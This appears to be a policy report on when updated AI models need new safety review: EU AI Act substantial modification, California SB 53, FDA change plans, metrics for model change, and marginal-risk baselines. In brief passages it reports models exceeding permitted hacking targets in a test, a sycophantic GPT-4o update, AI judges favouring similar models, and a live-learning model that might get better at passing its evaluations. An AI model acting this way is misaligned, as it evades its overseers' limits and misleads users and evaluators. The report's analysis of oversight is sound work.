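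### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system are judged against the provider's initial conformity assessment. The provider carries out this formal check before selling the system, to establish that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

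A substantially modified system legally counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider. A company also becomes the provider when it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a firm that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't changed the chatbot.

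A reassessment does not have to repeat every test. The AI Act borrowed the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, and the Commission's guide to that law, the Blue Guide, does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. For example, a hiring tool could keep learning from new applications as long as its behaviour stayed within the limits the provider had set.

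How a provider writes its first assessment affects how often it will need another. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. A provider that defines the system's purpose and planned changes broadly has more to assess at the start, but can make more updates later without repeating the assessment.

Ferrario illustrates the importance of this first description with two border-control systems from the same vendor. They are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor wants to charge more for it. On his account, whether they are the same system depends on whether speed was among the requirements by which the vendor promised to judge them. By the same reasoning, an update that makes a system slower affects compliance only if the original requirements, properly interpreted, covered speed.

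These rules do not apply yet. CERRE wrote in June 2026, after EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone them but before they formally adopted the change. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring tools, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

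### Where CERRE finds the test unclear

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. It then starts using the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the first assessment covered all these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification.

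Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might use it for all vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, which would affect many more people. It might retrain the system on the last year's applications, which could slightly alter its performance for different demographic groups. It might use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one whose predictions differ noticeably. CERRE finds no clear line between routine and substantial updates among these changes. It considers a change of purpose substantial if the system moves from one listed high-risk use to another, but finds it ambiguous whether expanding the purpose within a single listed use is also substantial.

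The test also applies to only one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses several systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Two others use those estimates, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and no vendor has clearly made a modification that requires a review.

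General-purpose systems pose a different problem because they often have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a chatbot. Personnel staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some then use it to compare candidates. At some point the company may have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to. Adding tools makes the problem harder, because an agent that plans its own work could enter a high-risk area by itself.

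The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Companies commonly try out an update by sending some of their users' requests to the new version, as OpenAI did in the small trial before its GPT-4o update. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act has rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which require a test plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

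CERRE recommends that the AI Office publish criteria for identifying substantial modifications, a typology of changes, and lists of examples that do and do not qualify. It suggests learning from the Commission's draft guidance on cybersecurity law, where the test is whether a software update introduces new or increased risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. It wants routine updates not to count as substantial modifications, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. As a safeguard, the AI Office could require periodic checks of whether a series of small updates had added up to a substantial modification.

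The paper belongs to a series that receives support or input from CERRE's members, including Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which have an interest in a narrow test. According to the paper, its views are the author's own. Its examples are still credible, since anyone can check them against the wording of the Act. The recommendation to exclude routine updates is more open to dispute, because the parties often disagree about whether an update is routine.

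### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and to describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

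SB 53 requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Because the law does not define "substantially modified", large developers set much of the trigger themselves. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. This gives some legal force to rules that developers had already written voluntarily.

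Compute determines which models the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. If pretraining took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later reinforcement learning took 2 × 10²⁵, the resulting model would be covered even though neither stage alone reached the threshold. Developers therefore cannot avoid the law by dividing training into stages. A frontier model also remains a frontier model after a minor update, so the only remaining question is whether the modification was substantial.

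California's law mainly requires disclosure. A developer can release a substantially modified model on the same day as its report, and the law sets no level of risk above which the developer must withhold the model. Under the EU code, a company that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its old justification may release the changed model only after completing a new assessment and finding the risk acceptable.

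New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to the California law, which should make it easier for a developer to use the same procedures in both states.

### Approval of planned changes to medical devices

Medical devices most commonly reach the market through FDA clearance, which compares a device with an earlier one. The manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use, or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The word "could" makes the second test more cautious than one that requires proof of an effect.

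This rule was a problem for manufacturers of AI devices because each retraining might improve a device but could also require a new submission. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a manufacturer should use the plan to describe the specific modifications it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

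Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, provided it follows the agreed methods. A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on new images if the new version performed at least as well on a fixed set of tests. It could also allow the software to work with additional types of scanner. The FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use this plan to add tumour detection.

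The exemption in Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act works similarly, but a regulator may not approve the plan in advance. The FDA examines a change control plan itself, whereas under the AI Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out their own conformity assessments. These providers both propose the limits on future changes and decide whether those limits are adequate, although the authorities can examine the documentation later.

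Advance approval works best when the developer can specify the planned changes and how to test them. This is feasible for a stroke detector, which has one task and a measurable error rate. It is much harder for a general-purpose model, because further training may affect many abilities that the plan doesn't cover.

### How the tests treat the example releases

The table applies the tests to the three invented releases. It assumes Model A is large enough to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules and California's law. For the rules on high-risk systems and medical devices, it assumes a company has made the same changes to a hospital triage product based on Model A. The entries are interpretations of the rules, because no court has decided these cases.

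| Test | A.1: more training | A.2: browsing and code tools | A.3: ten times the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original developer | Same model; duties continue | Same model; duties continue | Same model; duties continue |
| EU guidelines, another company | New provider above one third of the original compute | Below the compute threshold, unless connecting the tools involved extensive training | No modification |
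| EU code of practice | Full assessment first if the training undermines the old justification | Full assessment first if the tools undermine it, which is likely | Full assessment if the change in use undermines it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | Probably a new assessment, unless planned | Unclear if the purpose stays the same |
| California, SB 53 | New report if substantial under the developer's criteria | The same, though the weights have not changed | Probably no report |
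| FDA | New submission if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless an authorised plan covers it | Probably a new submission | Probably none, if the intended use and patients are the same |

For A.1, the result depends on whether a test measures the size of the training run or its effects. Suppose the extra training used 2% of the original computation and happened to weaken the model's refusals. If another company did the training, it would fall far below the one-third threshold. If the developer did it, the code could require a full assessment before release, because the code's test is whether the old justification still holds. The compute test is much easier to check, and a company can apply it before training begins. Tests based on effects can detect a small but dangerous modification, but only after someone has looked for the effects.

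A.2 shows the limits of the compute test most clearly, since connecting a model to a browser may involve no training. Under the code, additional tools may be a ground for reassessment, and CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes tools that let a system work more autonomously. It is less clear whether California's SB 53 applies. A developer could argue that the law covers modified models, and that A.2 is an unmodified model with new software around it. The developer's own framework might rule out this argument, as OpenAI's does by covering significant new features.

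A test based on intended purpose would trigger a review if a hospital began using a triage product to decide which patients to discharge, even if nobody had altered the software. But if the provider retrained the product for its existing purpose and made it less accurate for elderly patients, only the compliance test would trigger one.

Most of the legal tests don't cover A.3, and neither did most developers' frameworks. The code of practice is the best legal basis for reviewing it, because companies can tie their quick evaluations to user access and must do a full assessment if a change in use undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. CERRE's retailer faces the same uncertainty about review when it extends its ranking system from entry-level jobs to every vacancy. The software and its purpose stay the same, but an error that once affected a few hundred applicants might now affect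 several thousand.

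## How can the size of a change be measured?

Many review rules, in companies' frameworks and in law, apply only if a change is "significant", "material" or "substantial". People can disagree about what those words mean, and a number would give them something to check. In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to get one. A tester can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and measure how differently they behave, or estimate the change from facts about the update, such as how much computation and data went into it. The estimate is usually quicker and cheaper, but it is useful only if it predicts what the tests would have found.

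### Distances between capability profiles

A capability profile is a list of scores, one per ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use four broad abilities: attention and search, language, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced the scoring method. Each test question is rated for how much of each ability it demands, and a model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds about half the time.

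Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing two profiles by their L1 distance. For each ability, the tester takes the difference between the old and new scores, ignores whether it is a rise or a fall, and adds up the results:

L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

Here a₁ to aₙ are the original model's scores and b₁ to bₙ are the altered model's. The L-infinity distance, written L∞, keeps only the largest of these differences:

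L∞ = the largest of |a₁ − b₁|, |a₂ − b₂|, …, |aₙ − bₙ|

L1 measures how much the abilities have changed in total, and L∞ measures how much the most altered ability has changed.

Suppose Model B, another invented model, has passed a full review with a score of 3.0 for each of the four abilities. An L1 distance of 0.5 triggers a new review. The developer then releases three updates, each raising two abilities by 0.2.

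| Version | Search | Language | Learning | Reasoning | L1 from previous release | L1 from Model B | L∞ from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B (reviewed) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| B.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

If the reference version is the previous release, no update triggers a review, because each is only 0.4 from its predecessor. Yet B.3 is 1.2 from the reviewed version, more than twice the threshold. With enough updates of this size, the model could change by any amount without another review.

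If the reference version is the last one fully reviewed, B.2 triggers a review because it is 0.8 away. Once B.2 has passed, it becomes the reference version, and B.3 needs no review because it is only 0.4 away. Under this rule, every release is either less than 0.5 from a reviewed version or gets reviewed itself. This only works if a quick check doesn't count as a full review. If a short automated test could make B.1 the new reference version, the developer would again be comparing each release with its predecessor.

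The comparison with the previous release is still useful to engineers who want to know what the latest update changed. Comparing with the reviewed version takes more work, because the developer has to keep that version available and retest it whenever the tests improve. Without retesting, an apparent improvement in the model could be the result of better tests.

### When the distances add up

In the example, the three steps of 0.4 add up to 1.2, which is also the distance from Model B. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 partly because the steps add up this way when successive updates change different abilities or move each ability in a consistent direction. The two figures differ when one update reverses another. If B.4 lowered search and reasoning by 0.2 each, it would be only 0.8 from Model B, although the four steps total 1.6. The total is never smaller than the distance from the reviewed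 version, so a developer that has recorded only the steps can use their total as a cautious estimate, though this leads to some unnecessary reviews.

The L∞ distances between successive versions add up to the total distance less often, because the same ability has to change the most in every update, and in the same direction. Each of Model B's updates is an L∞ distance of 0.2 from the version before it, but B.3 is only 0.4 from Model B, not 0.6.

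L1 can hide a jump in one ability. An update that raised reasoning by 0.45 and left the other three abilities unchanged would not trigger a review, but one that raised all four by 0.13 would, because its L1 distance is 0.52. If the jump in reasoning is more worrying, the developer could add a second trigger, such as an L∞ distance of 0.3.

Adding more abilities to the profile makes jumps harder to see, because the random errors in their scores add up. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, two tests of an unchanged model would be about 0.23 apart on average with four abilities, and about 0.9 apart with sixteen. To avoid frequent false alarms, the threshold for sixteen abilities would have to be well above 0.9, and a single ability could then rise by that much without being noticed.

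Even L∞ can't detect a jump in an ability that isn't in the profile, and the four broad abilities in the profile don't include hacking or knowledge of pathogens. Such abilities can improve faster than expected. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, significantly outperformed that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A trigger meant to catch severe risks therefore needs a separate score and limit for each dangerous ability.

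Both distances also treat losses and gains alike. If compression lowered three of Model B's abilities by 0.2 each, the L1 distance of 0.6 would trigger a review. A review is sensible if a hospital relies on the model, but less so if the only concern is help with weapons.

### Comparing individual answers

Two models can each answer half the questions in a test correctly without getting any of the same questions right. To measure such differences, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed chance-adjusted probability agreement (CAPA). It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options in multiple-choice questions:

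CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the observed agreement on one question, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The result is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The tester then averages this over all the questions.

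Chance agreement is what two unrelated models would reach if they were as accurate as these two:

chance agreement = q₁ × q₂ + (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (k − 1)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and k is the number of options in a question. The part before the plus sign covers agreement on the right answer, and the rest covers agreement on the same wrong one.

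A CAPA of 1 means that both models are always certain of the same option. At 0, they agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and at −1 they disagree completely. A low score indicates a large change, so a trigger based on CAPA would require a review when the score fell below a limit.

Because CAPA adjusts for chance, the same rate of agreement can give very different scores. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, chance alone would produce 81% agreement, and CAPA is about 0.46. If both are 50% accurate, chance alone would produce 33% agreement, and CAPA is 0.85.

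A model compared with itself doesn't necessarily score 1 on CAPA. Suppose that on every four-option question it gives 70% probability to the right answer and 10% to each of the others. The observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 52%, so CAPA is 0, even though the model hasn't changed. A tester should compare the original model with itself before choosing a limit.

CAPA and the profile distances can give opposite results. An update may change many answers but leave the profile the same if the model improves on some questions and gets worse on others of similar difficulty. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that although average scores are rising, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. An update may also leave all the easier answers unchanged and greatly improve the hardest ones, which could raise an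 ability score a lot but barely change CAPA.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one, because covering its full range of uses with CAPA would take an impractical number of benchmarks. They consider CAPA better for finding narrow changes in a chosen field. CAPA also suits multiple-choice tests much better than the long tasks AI agents now perform, which have no fixed list of answers to compare.

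Goel and colleagues also tested nine AI models as judges, and all nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a developer used Model B to grade B.1's answers, the results might therefore be too favourable.

### Estimating change from compute and data

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider several proxies for the size of an update: its cost, the computation it took, the amount and variety of data, and how strongly it altered the model, such as how many weights it changed. A developer knows most of these before running any tests, but some do not apply to every update. Quantisation, for instance, needs no new data, so the best available proxy is how much it reduces the precision of the weights.

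There is also no general way to infer the size of a change in behaviour from the computation used, because the same amount of computation can have very different effects. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added weights and use much less computation than retraining the whole model. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest finding a separate rate for each common method by experiment. To study quantisation, researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the number of bits predicted the size of that change well, a regulator could set its threshold in bits and skip the testing. The study does not report any results from these experiments. The models it suggests for the quantisation experiment, such as GPT-2, are far smaller than today's leading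 models, so researchers would have to check whether the results also held for larger ones.

Compute-based triggers are especially likely to miss training that teaches a model to reason for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this training can bring significant gains with very little data and computation. An outside company could probably do it while staying far below the EU's one-third threshold.

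### Gains without any training

An update that involves no training has zero training compute, however much it improves the system. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training: how long a model reasons, how many attempts it gets, and what scaffolding it uses (software that gives it tools and memory and organises its work). Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ if the model can try repeatedly or reason at length. These figures are illustrative, but good experimental evidence now supports the general point.

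OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to the harness, the software that connects a model to the benchmark's unfamiliar puzzle games. One change let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised older parts of the record instead of deleting them. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any retraining.

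ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect, so the evidence does not come only from OpenAI, which has an interest in high scores for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on a set of games kept out of public view. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Scores with the second harness are also so close to 100% that they leave almost no room to measure the next improvement.

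In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They raised the usual limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Scores on mathematics, cybersecurity and some other tests rose substantially. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the leading models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 hours when the limit was 2.5 million tokens. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to roughly 14 hours. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

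AISI found that increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in simulated attacks on computer networks by up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no technical skill to get this gain.

A low limit can also make an update look smaller than it is, because newer models tend to benefit more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing versions at the same limits, over a wide range. Testing under equal conditions isolates the effect of a change to the model, but it may hide a change to the system. Without its tools, A.2 would behave exactly like A.1, so both L1 and L∞ would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this result because they are asking whether the model is new, and they count tools as part of the surrounding system. A safety review should also compare each version as users will get it, with its own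 tools and limits.

### Changes in what a model tends to do

An update can change what a model tends to do (its propensities) without changing what it can do. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Partly reversing the change inside the model, at the layer where the two versions diverged, brought the rate back up to 22.6%. A test of medical knowledge might have missed the problem, because a model can identify the symptoms of an emergency and still fail to recommend urgent care.

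Propensities can also improve while capabilities grow. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the more capable Astra did so in none. A test of hacking skill would not have measured this tendency. But OpenAI designed the test itself, around one kind of failure, so the result may not hold in other situations.

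Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding propensities to the capability profile, but leave the details to future work. One difficulty is combining the scores, since there is no obvious way to add a fall of 18 percentage points in urgent-care advice to a rise of 0.2 in reasoning. Setting a separate limit for each score avoids this problem, but someone still has to think of each propensity in advance. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

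### Systems that learn after launch

So far, each version has had fixed weights for a tester to examine. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from a governance research group, describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as people accept or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals often turn out to have good reasons, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, the model in use is no longer the one that was evaluated for safety, although the developer never released an update.

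For models that keep learning after release, Oxford AIGI proposes "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation whenever the model had moved too far from its evaluated state. Such a model has no previous release to compare against, so the reference version would have to be a saved copy of the model that passed the review. The developer could run the tests on a frozen copy of the current model, because the live model might learn from them and get better at passing. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI thought leading models were still far from learning continuously on a large scale.

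Memory is a more common case. If a chatbot stores facts about a user and reads them before answering, its weights stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues say this changes the model's input, not the model. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that an agent whose lasting memory gradually changes how it operates is hard to fit into an assessment made before launch. To detect this drift, a tester would have to leave the memory in place, and each user's copy might give different results.

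A regularly retrained system can change its behavior even when the training procedure stays the same. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the accuracy a provider declares for such a system should describe the whole procedure rather than a single trained model. A developer could run the procedure several times, measure how much the results normally vary, and investigate any new version that falls outside that range.

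Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. For now, each new version has to be tested after training. The FDA's guidance on change control plans takes this approach. If a planned modification fails the acceptance criteria set beforehand, the manufacturer should record the failure and not introduce the change.

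### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates a year, and four of them introduce a hazard. With a threshold of 0.5, it reviews ten updates and finds two of the hazards. With a threshold of 0.3, it reviews 40 and finds three. Finding the third hazard takes 30 more reviews, 29 of them unnecessary. The extra reviews may be well worth doing if the hazard could kill people, but not if it would only annoy them. Even a very low threshold might miss the fourth hazard if it is a propensity that the profile doesn't measure.

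Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that policymakers choosing a threshold may need data on how many altered models would count as new at each setting. Policymakers would also need to know how many of those models turned out to be hazardous, which means reviewing some below the threshold.

False alarms can waste time and money. Ferrario points out that under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, reassessment after a substantial modification also means waiting for a new certificate. Thorough testing of general-purpose models is also getting more expensive. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so on hard tasks even modest further gains require very high limits.

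Requiring a full review does the most harm when it delays a safety fix. OpenAI released its first fix for the sycophantic GPT-4o update late on the Sunday after the update came out, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025). If OpenAI had needed a full review first, people would have used the faulty version for longer.

Measures of distance can make such delays more likely, because a good fix may change behaviour a great deal. For example, training that removes a model's knowledge of pathogens should produce a large difference on a test of that knowledge. If a developer restores an old version and compares it with the faulty release, the change is as large as the faulty update was. The developer should instead compare the restored version with the same version as it was originally reviewed. The distance is then zero, and the developer only needs to check whether the earlier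 review is still valid.

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, would base the amount of review on the kind of update rather than on a measured distance between versions. Its examples of updates that need a comprehensive assessment are longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. The Future Society also wants regulators to encourage safety improvements, and developers to publish standard documentation for every change and monitor how updates affect model behaviour over time.

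This approach lets a developer classify an update before testing it. As the iPhone example shows, the approach can also cover wider access, which capability profiles miss. But the developer may choose the wrong category, or a convenient one. The Future Society acknowledges that the hard part is defining and measuring changes well enough to stop large capability gains from getting through without proper review.

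The two methods would work better together. The kind of update could determine the minimum level of review, and a large distance from the last reviewed version could raise it. An urgent safety fix could go out after quick tests for new dangerous capabilities and weaker refusals, followed by a full assessment if the tests found a large change. This faster route should apply only to the fix, so a developer that added web search to the same release would have to hold that feature back until it had been reviewed.

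## Added risk compared with what?

The risk that a change to a model adds depends partly on what people can already do without it, so measuring the size of the change is not enough. A large jump in test scores may add hardly any risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere, while a small improvement may add a lot if it supplies the last thing an attacker lacked. Many assessors therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline.

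In AI policy, the idea developed during a dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some researchers had warned that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already online. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that such disputes would continue until both sides stated what they were comparing the models with. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search.

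### Six steps for one kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues assess each kind of misuse separately, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
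5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two cases and got opposite results. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the tuned version, people with no special skill could use it. Defence looked hard because many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. The researchers thought it more realistic to act against the tuned versions and the images themselves.

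"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders could run the same tools first, and language models were helping to improve them. The judgement dates from February 2024 and assumed that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so anyone who wants to rely on the low rating today would have to repeat the assessment.

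Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. On their own, those studies did not show that open models had made society less safe, though their findings may still be correct. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no step for weighing a model's benefits against its risks and can't deal with threats that nobody has thought of. They did not offer it as a complete method for deciding what to release.

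### Proportion and measurement

One reason to use marginal risk is that it keeps restrictions in proportion to the harm a model adds. Criminals were sending scam emails long before language models existed. If a regulator judged every model by the total risk of scams, it would have to restrict models that give scammers nothing new, without reducing the number of scams. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, matches scrutiny to the difference a release is likely to make. A release more capable than the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below that level gets a simplified evaluation.

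The other reason is that a comparison may be possible when an estimate of total risk is not. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To find the error rate of either, an organisation needs the right answers, which may arrive late or never, cost too much to establish, or be missing from the records. A hospital, for example, may not know how often its nurses misjudge the urgency of a case, but it can still find where an AI triage tool disagrees with them and look closely at those patients.

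The result is reassuring only to the extent that the old process was safe. Chen and colleagues note that people may consider long-standing systems safe merely by convention. If the nurses miss one emergency in twenty and the tool misses the same ones, the comparison will show no added risk, even though the hospital will still be missing one emergency in twenty.

### How an uplift study applies a baseline

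Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the baseline tools. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to groups, give every group the same task and time limit, and vary only the tools. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better just because its members are more skilled.

Suppose the developer of A.2 recruits 400 people with basic training in biology and splits them into four groups of 100. It gives them all a harmless laboratory problem that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The numbers are invented.

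| Tools allowed | How many of 100 succeed | Uplift from A.2 against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10 | 16 points |
| A.1, the developer's previous model | 22 | 4 points |
| The best model from a competitor | 25 | 1 point |
| A.2 | 26 | – |

All three figures for uplift are correct. The 16 points are the combined effect of several years of AI progress, most of which A.2 inherited from earlier models. The 4 points are the effect of this update, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether an old assessment still holds. The 1 point is what A.2 adds for someone who already knows about the competitor's model, can access it and is willing to use it. A developer that published only the last figure could truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing.

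When human performance is the baseline, the model does the task itself and the developer compares its score with people's scores. This can show whether a model matches an expert, but not how much it would help a beginner.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a study has to be. By the usual statistical standards, a study needs about 90 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 26%, but roughly 30,000 per group to detect a rise from 25% to 26%. With only 100 per group, the true difference between A.2 and the competitor's model could easily be ten points in either direction. Comparisons with the latest rival are therefore the most likely to find "no significant difference", whether or not a difference exists. Comparison makes marginal risk easier to measure than total risk, but much of that advantage disappears when the two things compared are nearly the same.

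An older baseline is also hard to recreate. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers who want to reproduce the tools of 2021 have to block part of the ordinary web, and they can't undo what volunteers have since learned from chatbots.

Early uplift studies used the internet as their baseline. Kapoor et al. cite two from 2024, Mouton et al. and Patwardhan et al., which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor et al. add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. If so, a study of access to information can't show how much risk a model adds, because the model might help more or less with the practical work. Both studies also tested models that are now several generations old.

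### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems and a post-AI baseline as a world that includes the riskiest available models. In the invented study, the first row is a pre-AI baseline and the third is a post-AI baseline.

The main difference is that a post-AI baseline moves, because each new model becomes part of the world against which assessors compare the next one. Alaga and Chen warn that every model may then look safe when judged by its added risk, while the combined risk from AI becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state which type of baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it gets too high.

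Even a "pre-AI" baseline needs a date. Alaga and Chen give the technology of 2023 as an example, but GPT-4 came out in March of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses an earlier date. A model reaches its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats, meaning help they would not have had with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI kept the same baseline in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026.

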